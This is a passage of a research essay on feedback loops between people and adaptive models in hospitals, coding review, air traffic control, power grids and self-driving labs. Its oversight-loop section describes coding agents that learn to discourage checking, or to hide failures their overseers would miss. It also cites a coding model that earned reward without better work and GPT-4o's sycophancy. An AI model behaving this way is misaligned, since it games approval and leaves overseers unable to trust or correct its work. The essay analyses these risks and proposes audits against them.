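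One study simulated this with 31,269 intensive care records, in which about 10% of patients had died. The model initially raised false alarms for 20% of survivors. The study reports that when clinicians follow every prediction, the false alarm rate "grows uncontrollably with the number of updates".

In one test, the model's AUROC stayed stable throughout. Retraining had made alarms easier to trigger but had barely changed the order in which the model ranked patients, and AUROC depends only on that order. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the change in alarms.

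Adam and colleagues, unusually, let both the clinicians and the model adapt. In some simulations, clinicians followed the model less often as its false alarm rate rose. This slowed the loop for one type of model but not for another. The simulated clinicians judged the model by its false alarm rate on the original training data. For the second type of model that rate fell, so the clinicians trusted it more, even though false alarms among new patients were still increasing. The study assumed this rule for trust. In practice, trust may respond much more weakly to errors, as it did among the physicians with the failing heart-sound system.

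Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis, so the size of the effect is not a forecast for a real hospital. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would have died and 180 of the survivors would have set off false alarms. If every false alarm led to a death, deaths would rise to 280, and the hospital would surely notice.

Leaving out doubtful records worked better for them than for Vaid and colleagues. Dropping every new patient for whom the model had predicted death worked almost as well as removing exactly the mistaken labels. But the two simulations corrupt the data in opposite ways, so a fix that works for one loop may not work for the other.

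In the simple rule, e is positive when a prediction brings about the predicted outcome and negative when it prevents that outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes hypothetical cases of both. In one, a model gives certain transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer a machine that oxygenates the blood to anyone below 10%, so these patients die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. Better machines might have saved them, but no one could learn this from the records. Both loops could run in the same hospital, and in the total count, the deaths the model prevents would partly offset the deaths it causes.

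### Evidence since 2025

More recent clinical work has explained the problem better but has not measured it in a working hospital. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated clinicians who treated more patients because of a published model's alerts. The model never changed, but it seemed to get worse as more treatments succeeded. In a further simulation, a rise of 0.16 in the probability of treatment distorted the model's apparent sensitivity by about 40% and the apparent share of alerts that were correct by about 65%.

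A hospital may therefore abandon a good model because it looks bad, or retrain it on misleading records and make it worse.

Never retraining a model is also risky, because patients and treatments change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* compared a fixed model with regularly retrained ones on six years of emergency department data. Retraining every six months raised accuracy from 83.0% to 85.9% and the AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. Because the simulation used past records, its predictions couldn't affect which patients the hospital admitted, so there was no feedback loop that could cause harm. Retraining a deployed model would bring both the benefits and the dangers, and none of these studies shows which would be larger.

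### The oversight loop

A clinical record at least contains an event, such as a death, even if the model helped cause or prevent it. When developers train an agent on approvals, the record may contain only the overseer's response. This allows the loop Mitchell and colleagues describe, in which training on tired people's approvals favours output that is easy to approve.

Suppose a coding agent can present its work in two styles. Style A explains each change and mentions doubts, while style B gives a short, confident summary. Reviewers check 80% of the items in style A but only 20% in style B, because B looks finished. Their checks catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of correct items, and they approve whatever they don't check. If c is the share of items they check and p the share that contain errors, then

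approved = 1 − c × (0.8 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p))

undetected errors = p × (1 − 0.8 × c).

| Share of all items | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 80% |
| Checked | 80% | 20% |
| Approved | 90% | 96% |
| Approved despite an error | 3.6% | 16.8% |
| Approved and correct | 86.4% | 79.2% |

Reviewers approve 96% of style B's items and 90% of style A's, even though more than four times as many errors get through with B. If they checked both styles equally often, they would approve more of A's items, 90% to 84% when checking 80% of each and 97.5% to 96% when checking 20%. B's advantage comes entirely from discouraging checks, and it lasts as long as reviewers check fewer than half of B's items.

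An agent trained on these approvals would move towards style B, and its approval rate would rise as its work got worse. Mitchell and colleagues also say that an agent could learn which failures its overseers are likely to notice, and choose plans or timing that hide the rest. In the example, a check would then catch fewer than 80% of errors, so even diligent reviewers would miss more.

The figures are invented, and the gap between checking 80% and 20% is wide. Some errors would also lead to bug reports, which could make reviewers more careful or lead them to distrust the confident summaries. But if the errors took months to surface, several new versions of the model might already have learned from the approvals.

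Mitchell and colleagues argue that better training on human preferences solves the problem only if users' preferences track the quality of their oversight. Some people expect such training to work because users can give low ratings to output that is hard to oversee. In the example, preferences do not track the quality of oversight, because the reviewers' own responses favour style B.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar, hypothetical loop in radiology. Physicians confirm an AI system's suggestions, the system learns from the confirmations, and the physicians gradually lose the independent judgement that could correct it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people and systems that adapt to each other may have several stable states, some much worse than others, and that small details of how a system is introduced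 could determine which one they reach. Two teams with the same coding agent might then keep rewarding different styles of work because one began by checking everything and the other began under deadline pressure.

### The GPT-4o update

User feedback has contributed to at least one documented bad update. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing a version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

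OpenAI trains such models by rewarding responses according to several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

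The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. The company later called that decision wrong.

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had added to training. If people reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it in the trial too. In its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributes the problem to paying too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

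It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. User feedback also helped reveal the fault, as one of the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the release.

OpenAI's update is also an incomplete example of the oversight loop. People's responses contributed to a worse model, but those people were chat users who liked agreement, not tired overseers who had stopped checking. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and did not report whether it had changed anyone's judgement, or whether any such change had influenced another version.

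### Which parts of the loop have evidence

Researchers have observed several parts of the oversight loop separately. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer planted dangerous commands when the commands came late in a session. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy, so an answer's style can affect how closely people examine it. Cursor trains its coding models on users' responses, and one of them, Composer, learned to earn reward without doing better work. GPT-4o became worse after OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in training.

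The connection between these parts is a plausible inference, since each step needs only ordinary behaviour from people and ordinary training methods. But none of this evidence shows a deployed model shifting towards a style because that style made people check less, or people then checking even less because of the shift. Developers also use tests, other reward signals and complaints, any of which might stop the loop early.

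Researchers could test for this loop directly by training two versions of an agent from the same starting point, one on approvals alone and one on approvals that independent reviewers had verified. They would then plant the same errors in both versions' work and measure how many the overseers caught. If the loop is real, overseers should catch fewer errors in the work of the version trained on approvals alone, and the gap should widen over successive rounds of training.

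### Breaking the loop with independent outcomes

Mitchell and colleagues argue that approvals can be part of training only if developers audit them against independent measures of how good the oversight was. The coding example shows why this would help. If developers reward only approved items that later prove correct, style A scores higher, at 86.4% to 79.2%, and discouraging checks is no longer rewarded.

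They could check a random sample instead of every item. About 4% of approved items in style A and 17.5% in style B contain errors, so an audit of 100 random approved items in each style would usually reveal the difference, if the auditors missed nothing. The auditors would need to run the code or test it against the original requirements, because if they read only the agent's summary, they might be as easy to persuade as the reviewers.

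Clinical warnings are harder to audit than code approvals because an alert can change whether the patient deteriorates. No one can tell for certain from the records what would have happened without it. Approving code doesn't change whether it contains a bug, so someone can still look for the bug later.

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes how hospitals can first run a model without showing staff its predictions. This gives them data on outcomes the model hasn't influenced, but the data become outdated once the model is in use. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use the model or not. This would measure the model's effect on patients, but the trial can take years, and the model may be out of date by the end.

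A hospital could also keep withholding a few alerts at random. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once the alerts have become part of normal care. In the earlier example, half of the patients with alerts would deteriorate without help, and staff could prevent 60% of those cases. If the hospital withheld 50 alerts, about 25 of those patients would deteriorate, including 15 whose deterioration staff could have prevented. The hospital's estimate of how often the alerts were right would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

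Ansari and colleagues propose to calculate the missing outcomes instead. They estimate how well the treatment works and how much more often clinicians give it because of the model, and from these they work out how many events the alerts prevented. In a simple case,

true share of correct alerts = observed share + events prevented / alerts raised.

With 100 alerts, 20 recorded events and 30 prevented ones, the corrected share of correct alerts is 20% + 30% = 50%, which is the right answer. In simulations, corrections of this kind closely tracked the model's true performance. So far the method covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed staff had prevented 30 events when they had prevented only 10, it would continue to count 50% of alerts as correct when the true figure was 30%.

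## Co-adaptation in control rooms

In control rooms, it is hard to tell whether a model is learning from its own influence, because there are few independent outcomes to check against. A serious failure may happen once in a decade, and operators usually deal with other problems before anyone can tell whether the model's plan or their own was better.

En-route air traffic controllers handle aircraft between airports. They keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and hand each one over to the next sector. Grid operators watch for overloaded power lines, because losing one line can overload others and start a blackout. Crews in nuclear plants follow written procedures for most of what they do, including emergencies. Operators of process plants, such as the one with the distillation column, adjust a continuous process and deal with its alarms. In all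 these jobs, colleagues share displays and one shift hands over to the next.

AI advice is still uncommon in the most time-critical control-room work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that controllers' tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts between aircraft, but do not suggest how to resolve them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulations.

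### Fast habits and slow software

An operator who receives 20 recommendations a shift and works 200 shifts a year will see 4,000 between annual software updates. Under the simple trust rule with a = 0.05, trust moves 64% of the way to a new level after 20 outcomes, or one shift if the operator learns how every recommendation turned out. Even if it takes ten times as long, the operator will have adapted within weeks to a model that stays the same all year.

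Much of the delay comes from certification. Before new software enters a safety-critical control room, engineers normally have to test it, argue that the change is safe, revise procedures and train the crews. A regulator may also have to approve it. Models that learn from data make this harder because their developers can't list in advance everything a model will do. Partly for this reason, *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes an agent that follows explicit rules instead. By contrast, Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours.

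Slow updates give operators time to learn where a version fails, but operators can learn only from failures that happen. If a dangerous event occurs once in ten years at a plant with five crews, there is about a one-in-ten chance that it will happen during the year a version is in use, and about a one-in-fifty chance that it will happen then on a particular crew's shift. Engineers will usually replace a version before anyone finds out how well it, or the operators who have come to rely on it, would handle such an event.

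Shift work also divides the experience that operators do get among several crews. If the adviser makes one noticeable error a week, each of five crews will see one every five weeks on average, but a crew has a 37% chance of seeing none in any five weeks. A wary crew may hand over to one that has never seen the adviser fail and won't know about the errors unless somebody mentions them. If engineers pool the crews' responses, they will train the next version on a mixture of wary and trusting ones.

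### Advice in the controller's own style

Air traffic researchers have run the most direct tests of whether a system should adapt to the individual operator. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) defines the title term as the degree to which a system's behaviour and apparent reasoning match the person's own. Several earlier attempts to automate the resolution of conflicts between aircraft had failed because controllers did not accept them. Westin argues that this was partly because the algorithms and the controllers solved problems differently.

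When two aircraft at the same height and speed are on tracks that cross at right angles and would reach the crossing together, the controller can turn either one behind or in front of the other, or turn both slightly. Under international right-of-way rules, the aircraft that has the other on its right should give way. Controllers often say they would turn one behind the other, because they can then watch the pair less closely. Others prefer to turn both so that the aircraft share the detour. An algorithm that minimises the distance flown may produce a different solution.

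All of these solutions can be safe. So a controller who rejects the algorithm's advice may be expressing a preference rather than correcting a mistake, and the flight's safe arrival won't show which.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

MUFASA, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, tested strategic conformance without building a model that could solve conflicts. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator. About three weeks later, they worked through the same traffic, but the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints so that the controllers wouldn't recognise it. This time an apparently automated adviser recommended a solution to each conflict, and the controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

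Half the recommendations were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solution. Westin reports that controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also agreed more strongly with their own solutions and responded to them about a second faster.

The amount of traffic mattered almost as much. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic, possibly because complex traffic left them no time to evaluate the recommendations fully. If so, an engineer looking only at acceptance rates could wrongly conclude that the adviser suited controllers best in busy sectors.

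These figures also show that a system could learn little about a controller's style from a single acceptance or rejection. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the advice was the controller's own solution by only about 1.3 (75.0/56.6). A rejection multiplies the odds that it was a colleague's by about 1.7 (43.4/25.0). The system would need many such responses, or a record of what the controller did instead.

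The simulator was far simpler than real work. It ran two-minute scenarios at four times normal speed, with no wind or changes in altitude. The controllers averaged only two and a half years of experience.

### Why controllers rejected themselves

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, puts the number at 61.) The controllers may have been inconsistent, or reluctant to take advice from a machine or from anyone. They may also have thought of a better solution since the first session.

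Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the cause by studying 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Each resolved the same right-angle conflict four times by hand, with other scenarios in between. Seven always turned the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, and four always turned it in front. If they had chosen at random each time, fewer than two of the 14 would have been this consistent on average. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers seem to have a stable general approach but vary in the details, so an exact replay of a controller's own solution could easily feel wrong to that controller.

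Controllers' stated preferences aren't a reliable guide to how they resolve conflicts. Seven of the 14 controllers consistently ended up with aircraft A passing behind B. When asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none chose taking A behind B, and four chose taking B behind A. A model trained on their actions would give different advice from one trained on their answers.

The test of bias against machines was too small to be conclusive. Five experienced controllers received the same kinds of advice, labelled as coming from either a controller or a machine, and rejected only one of 20 recommendations. They slightly favoured the human source in questionnaires. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so even a 95% acceptance rate among experienced controllers can include some disagreement. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 recommendations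 that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### What happened when researchers tried to train personal models

A later SESAR project, MAHALO, aimed to replace the replays with machine learning. SESAR JU, which runs the programme, said the system would learn each controller's style from their solutions, eye movements and physiological data.

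In the main study, reported in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden each resolve 36 conflicts manually, made up of six versions of six scenarios. They trained a neural network to predict which aircraft a controller would turn, and into which of 16 heading ranges. With only 36 examples per controller, about two for each range, the personal networks did not work well enough. The researchers instead built the personal models by hand, looking for patterns in how each controller had resolved the six versions of each scenario.

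There was enough data to train a group model, using 720 solutions for the Italian simulation and 1,296 for the Swedish one. A third model did not use controllers' decisions and optimised for safe separation and a short detour. Four to six weeks after the first session, the controllers returned and received advice from all three models.

The researchers also varied transparency, meaning how much the display revealed about the reason for the advice. The simplest version showed only the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third also gave a written explanation that included the distance at which the aircraft would pass. After removing two controllers with faulty data, the researchers compared how strongly the rest agreed with the advice:

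| Simulation | Conflict | Higher agreement | Lower agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | First | Optimised | Personal, group |
| Italy | Second | No overall difference | No overall difference |
| Sweden | First | Personal, optimised | Group |
| Sweden | Second | Personal, group | Optimised |

Personal advice did clearly better than optimised advice in one case out of four and clearly worse in another. These results do not fully justify Westin and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. In the first Italian conflict, controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice from their personal model. The personal models may have been poor, since most controllers had varied their solutions. Controllers' views of their own style may also differ from how they work, as the Swedish questionnaires suggested.

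Part of the explanation is the optimised model's target distance between aircraft, which was about 7 nautical miles in Italy but more than 10 in Sweden because the researchers had given the model different options. "Optimised" therefore meant something different in each country, and a controller could reasonably disagree with either version. Controllers whose own solutions left a gap similar to the model's tended to respond better to its advice.

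Transparency had no overall benefit, and if anything the more detailed displays reduced acceptance. Westin and colleagues suggest that controllers who could see the intended distance more easily noticed that they wanted a different one. That would improve oversight, but a developer who measured only acceptance would count it as a failure.

In MAHALO, the controllers' decisions shaped the models that later advised them. Their responses to the advice did not lead to another version of the models, so the study covered one pass from person to model and back. MUFASA had no learning model. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained personal networks for 12 novices, which made better predictions for the more consistent novices.

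### Good judgement or habit

A personal model can preserve a controller's skill at finding solutions that need little monitoring, but it can just as easily copy a habit of acting too late. The controller would probably accept the late advice because it matches what they would have done. A high acceptance rate would therefore be evidence that the model had copied the controller correctly, not that its advice was good.

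*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an early account of MAHALO, uses the term "Perfect AI" for a system that matches the controller and explains itself, and says such a system is "doing the right thing". That is true only if the controller's own solution would have been right, which the paper doesn't address. Westin and colleagues are more careful in the MUFASA follow-up and accept that matching the controller will sometimes reproduce human errors.

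Advice tailored to one controller also fits badly with teamwork and shift changes. One controller often works on the immediate traffic while another plans ahead, and each needs to understand what the other is doing. Westin notes that training deliberately makes working styles more alike for this reason. If each controller had a personal model, the advice for a developing conflict might change at handover just because the controller had changed. A group model avoids this, but in the first Swedish conflict it was the version controllers agreed with least, perhaps because an average of several styles doesn't match any one controller's style.

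The MUFASA team suggests using conformance when a system is introduced and reducing the conformance later. The adviser would at first recommend what the controller would have done. Once the controller trusted it, the adviser would gradually recommend better solutions. This would be co-adaptation by design, with the model adapting to the controller first and later training the controller to adapt.

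Nobody has tested the idea with controllers. A serious weakness is that controllers would trust the adviser because it had agreed with them, which is no evidence that its later, different advice is good. Westin's thesis warns that personalised systems can raise acceptance and trust regardless of how well they perform. Telling controllers when the adviser stops imitating them would be safer, but it might lose some of the acceptance the imitation had gained.

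### Newer air traffic systems

JARVIS, a more recent SESAR project, gives learned preferences less power. An existing tool generates conflict-free solutions, and the AI only ranks them by what controllers would prefer. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, describes a March 2025 simulation that compared this ranking with one based on expert judgement and with the existing tool alone. According to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*, eight licensed controllers took part, and the AI had learned from real controllers' decisions. If the existing tool works properly, a bad habit in the training data could move a clumsy solution to the top of the list but could not add an unsafe one.

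Other recent projects have also run simulations with controllers. Gauci, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction*, tested a system that forecasts and resolves areas of complex traffic. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes a virtual partner that would let one controller do work normally shared by two. This would remove the colleague best placed to notice if the controller stopped checking the AI's work.

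Planning tools are further along. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART in September 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*). The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes a system that predicts traffic before flights depart and helps the agency and airlines agree on routes and departure times. According to the magazine Flying, controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART updates its recommendations as conditions change during the day, but this is the fast loop, because new weather data can change a forecast without anyone retraining the model on what traffic managers did.

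Airline dispatchers already use a tool from the company that built SMART. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), a manager at Alaska Airlines recalls that dispatchers were sceptical at first but came round "relatively quickly". This is one of the few accounts of people adapting to such a system in routine use, but it comes from a manager and includes no measure of whether dispatchers' trust matches the tool's accuracy. Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports that members of Congress have asked the FAA to pause SMART around Washington and to disclose its safety testing, training and oversight.

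### Assistants for grid operators

In *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020), researchers at RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, explicitly propose co-adaptation. They argue that operators and machines could adapt to each other, instead of operators having to adapt to whatever engineers build. Operators need help because they are running ageing grids closer to their limits, with more uncertainty and more automation. The paper describes a design but doesn't report a trial.

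RTE also started a series of competitions in which AI agents run a simulated power network. Agents can practise in simulation on far more outages than any operator will meet in a career, which partly makes up for the rarity of real ones. But they don't learn from the people who run the real grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) criticises existing models for making too little use of operators' experience, much of which is hard to express mathematically.

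*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that recommends actions in under three seconds and predicts their effects. The operator confirms one, and the software then reads the new state of the grid and starts again, a step the paper describes as closing the human-in-the-loop workflow. The next recommendation reflects what happened to the grid, but the agent does not learn from the operator's reasons for choosing one action over another.

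*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, proposes that AI assistants should support operators' learning, motivation and appropriate trust. One way to do this is "mirroring", where the system reflects the operator's own style of decision-making, much like strategic conformance. The paper applies the framework to GridOptions, a tool that helps operators relieve overloaded lines and leaves them in full control. It concludes that co-learning and smooth feedback between operator and system still need to be developed. The paper does not measure whether operators change or whether a model changes in response to them.

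### Nuclear and process plants

Nuclear control rooms are moving from analogue instruments to digital screens, which by itself changes the operator's work. *AutoGraph* (2025) warns that digital systems place new mental demands on operators, especially in abnormal conditions, and can hide what the plant is doing. It also notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stresses human factors in control-room design. It proposes a structured map of screens, controls and procedures that would let software carry out some procedural steps. *NuHF-Claw* (2026) proposes an AI agent to support crews as they follow procedures. Both papers are research proposals, not reports of routine use, so they can't show whether crews and a model would change each other.

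Strict procedures would also make a log from a nuclear control room hard to learn from. If the adviser and the crew follow the same written procedure, they will agree nearly all the time, whether or not the crew has thought about the advice. When they disagree, the crew may be following a rule the adviser lacks, which Singh and colleagues call a protocol override. National laboratories could tell these cases apart by staging events that the usual procedure fits poorly in full-scale simulators, such as the one at Idaho National Laboratory.

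Process-plant studies have begun to collect the behavioural data that this would require. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) placed 92 volunteers in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, in four groups with different kinds of support, one of which included AI advice, and examined whether their behaviour could predict a correct response to an alarm. A similar method might eventually help distinguish considered acceptance of AI advice from automatic acceptance. However, the volunteers averaged 25 years old and had trained mainly as chemical engineers, so they are a poor guide to how crews with long-established habits would behave.

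Engineers could also ask operators to rate the advice. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a planned assistant for a particle-detector control room at CERN, where operators would mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These marks would be used to measure the assistant's accuracy, and the proposal also includes a comparison of how quickly staff detect incidents with and without it. Busy operators may skip the marks or fill them in without much thought, but a mark of "correct" is still a judgement about the advice, whereas operators may press "accept" for other reasons.

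### One conflict through a shift and an update

In a hypothetical control centre with an adviser like MAHALO's, two aircraft are due to cross at the same height. The adviser recommends a turn that will leave 7 nautical miles between them. The controller prefers 10 and turns the aircraft a little further. This fits the simulations, in which controllers' preferred distance influenced how they changed MAHALO's advice. MUFASA suggests that the same controller might accept the 7 miles in heavier traffic.

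Ten minutes later, a colleague takes over and sees an aircraft off its planned route. If the software shows only the current heading, the colleague can't tell whether the wider turn was a preference or a response to something the pilot said. Westin and colleagues raise the problem of handovers, but in their experiments one controller handled each conflict from start to finish.

The log records a larger turn than the adviser recommended, and both aircraft continue safely. They would also have been safe with the recommended turn, so the engineers can't tell from the outcome which turn was better.

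Over the following months, controllers might get used to tighter spacing. Glickman and Sharot's participants moved towards a classifier's bias within one session, but the MUFASA and MAHALO studies did not follow controllers through months of advice. If controllers did drift, certification would make it awkward to retrain the adviser. Suppose controllers prefer 10 miles at first, the adviser suggests 7, and the gap halves every six months. Engineers train a new version on the first six months of the log, when controllers chose about 9.2 miles on average. Testing and approval take another year, by which time controllers prefer about 7.4 miles.

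By the time the new version arrives, controllers prefer about 7.4 miles. The old adviser's recommendation was only 0.4 miles from that, while the new one's is 1.8 miles away, even though the engineers trained it to suit them. Controllers will start changing its advice again, this time to shorten the recommended distance. Bansal and colleagues showed in their web game that an update can disrupt habits people formed with the previous version, but no control-room study described here tested a second version on the same operators.

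The mismatch would not necessarily be bad. The extra distance uses more fuel and airspace, but it would also remind controllers of the margin they used to keep, when they might no longer notice that their margin had shrunk.

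## Co-adaptation in laboratories

The model in an automated laboratory can change after every experiment, while a control-room adviser may go a year without an update. Scientists can also repeat an experiment to check whether a surprising result was real, but air traffic controllers can't rerun an encounter between two aircraft. It should therefore be easier in a laboratory to observe how people and models change each other. The published studies describe in detail how the model changed and which materials it found, but they contain little about how the scientists changed.

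### How a self-driving laboratory works

Torresi and Friederich (2025), in *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs*, describe self-driving laboratories as combining robots, automation and machine learning to pursue goals that people set, without direct human intervention. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) breaks the work into a repeating cycle. For a chemist who wants a higher yield from a reaction, it would run as follows:

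| Step | What the laboratory does | Where people enter |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The model picks the next temperature, time and amount of catalyst | They choose the goal and set the limits |
| Run | Robots mix and heat the ingredients | They approve risky plans, fix faults and can stop the run |
| Measure | Instruments record a signal from the product | They decide which measurements to make |
| Interpret | Software turns the signal into a yield | They judge odd results |
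| Update | The model adds the yield to its data | They can change the model or the search |

People still do a good deal of the work in autonomous laboratories. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, makes powders around the clock. When a rack jams at night, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, according to Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026). People also decide what the laboratory investigates.

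Over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, the A-Lab's fault rate averaged about 3.9%. It generally fell over time, which Szymanski and colleagues attribute to staff learning how the equipment fails and adding that knowledge to the automatic error handling. This is a modest case of co-adaptation, although the staff changed the system by programming it, not by training a model on their behaviour.

Newer systems let AI agents take over some of the engineering. *Self-Building Labs*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues, describes agents that develop new robot skills in simulation while researchers set the goals and approve the plans. Approval matters more in a lab than in a chat because a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

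### Choosing the next experiment

Most self-driving laboratories choose experiments by Bayesian optimisation. This method needs a surrogate model, which is a statistical model that predicts the result of each untested recipe and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results, so its predictions are most certain near recipes the laboratory has already tried.

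An acquisition rule then combines the prediction and the uncertainty into a score, and the laboratory runs the recipe with the highest score. One widely used rule is expected improvement, the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero:

expected improvement = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ.

Here μ is the predicted result, σ its standard deviation and b the best result so far. Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

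Suppose the best yield so far is 70% and the laboratory can test one of two recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 2 points | 2.2 points |
| B | 65% | 12 points | 2.7 points |

The laboratory tests recipe B, although B has only about a 34% chance of beating the best yield so far, 70%. A poor result uses up one experiment and leaves the best yield unchanged, while a good result could be much better than anything A is likely to produce.

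Designers can add other considerations. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a broader rule:

score = expected value of the result + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk.

Someone has to choose the weights η, λ and κ, so even a laboratory that runs for weeks without interruption depends on human judgements about the value of knowledge, money and safety.

### How an expert's belief changes the search

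Scientists can also intervene during the search. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, suggests letting an expert reject the proposed experiment or pick one from a batch. The laboratory could consult the expert every time, or only when the model is very uncertain or several candidates look about equally good.

Experts seem to be most useful early in a series of experiments. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) describes a comparison of 50 expert chemists with Bayesian optimisation on the same reaction, which had a ten-dimensional space of possible conditions. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth. They worked separately, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would have done together.

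One way to combine them is to build the expert's belief into the surrogate model. In the example, a chemist might suspect that recipe B runs too hot and destroys the product. What happens next depends on how strongly the chemist states this:

| What the chemist tells the model about B | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 12 points | 2.7 points |
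| "Probably worse than you think" | 60% | 12 points | 1.4 points |
| "I'm confident it's about 60%" | 60% | 3 points | 0.0003 points |

Recipe A still scores 2.2, so either statement makes the laboratory test A instead. But suppose the chemist is wrong and B would yield 85%. With the milder belief, the laboratory will probably test B once it has little left to gain from A and similar recipes. Better yields from other recipes can delay this, because if the best yield rises to 73%, the expected improvement from B falls to about 0.9.

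If the chemist's belief is confident, the laboratory is unlikely ever to test B, so the model gets no data from that part of the search that could contradict the chemist. A temperature limit that excludes B has the same effect. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem because they left so few "high sensitivity" patients untreated.

Mistaken optimism is easier to correct than mistaken pessimism. If the chemist wrongly expects an 85% yield from a recipe that gives 50%, the laboratory soon tries it and learns the actual yield. Searches that use expert beliefs should therefore tend to correct overestimates but leave underestimates in place. No laboratory study described here tested this by giving the model beliefs known to be wrong.

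A chemist's preference between results changes what the laboratory is looking for. Suppose a chemist prefers a sample with 70% yield and 97% purity to one with 74% yield and 90% purity. If the model scores samples as yield + k × purity, this choice implies that k is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. Of the next two candidates, the first has a predicted yield of 75% and purity of 90%, and the second has a predicted yield of 72% and purity of 96%. The laboratory would run the first if it considered only yield, but it now runs the second, which scores higher whenever k is above 0.5.

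In practice, a single choice is noisy evidence of what the chemist prefers. That preference may also change as the chemist sees more samples, through the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues observed. No measurement can show which preference is right, just as none can show how much weight operators should give to safety margin.

### A laboratory that suggests when to change the search

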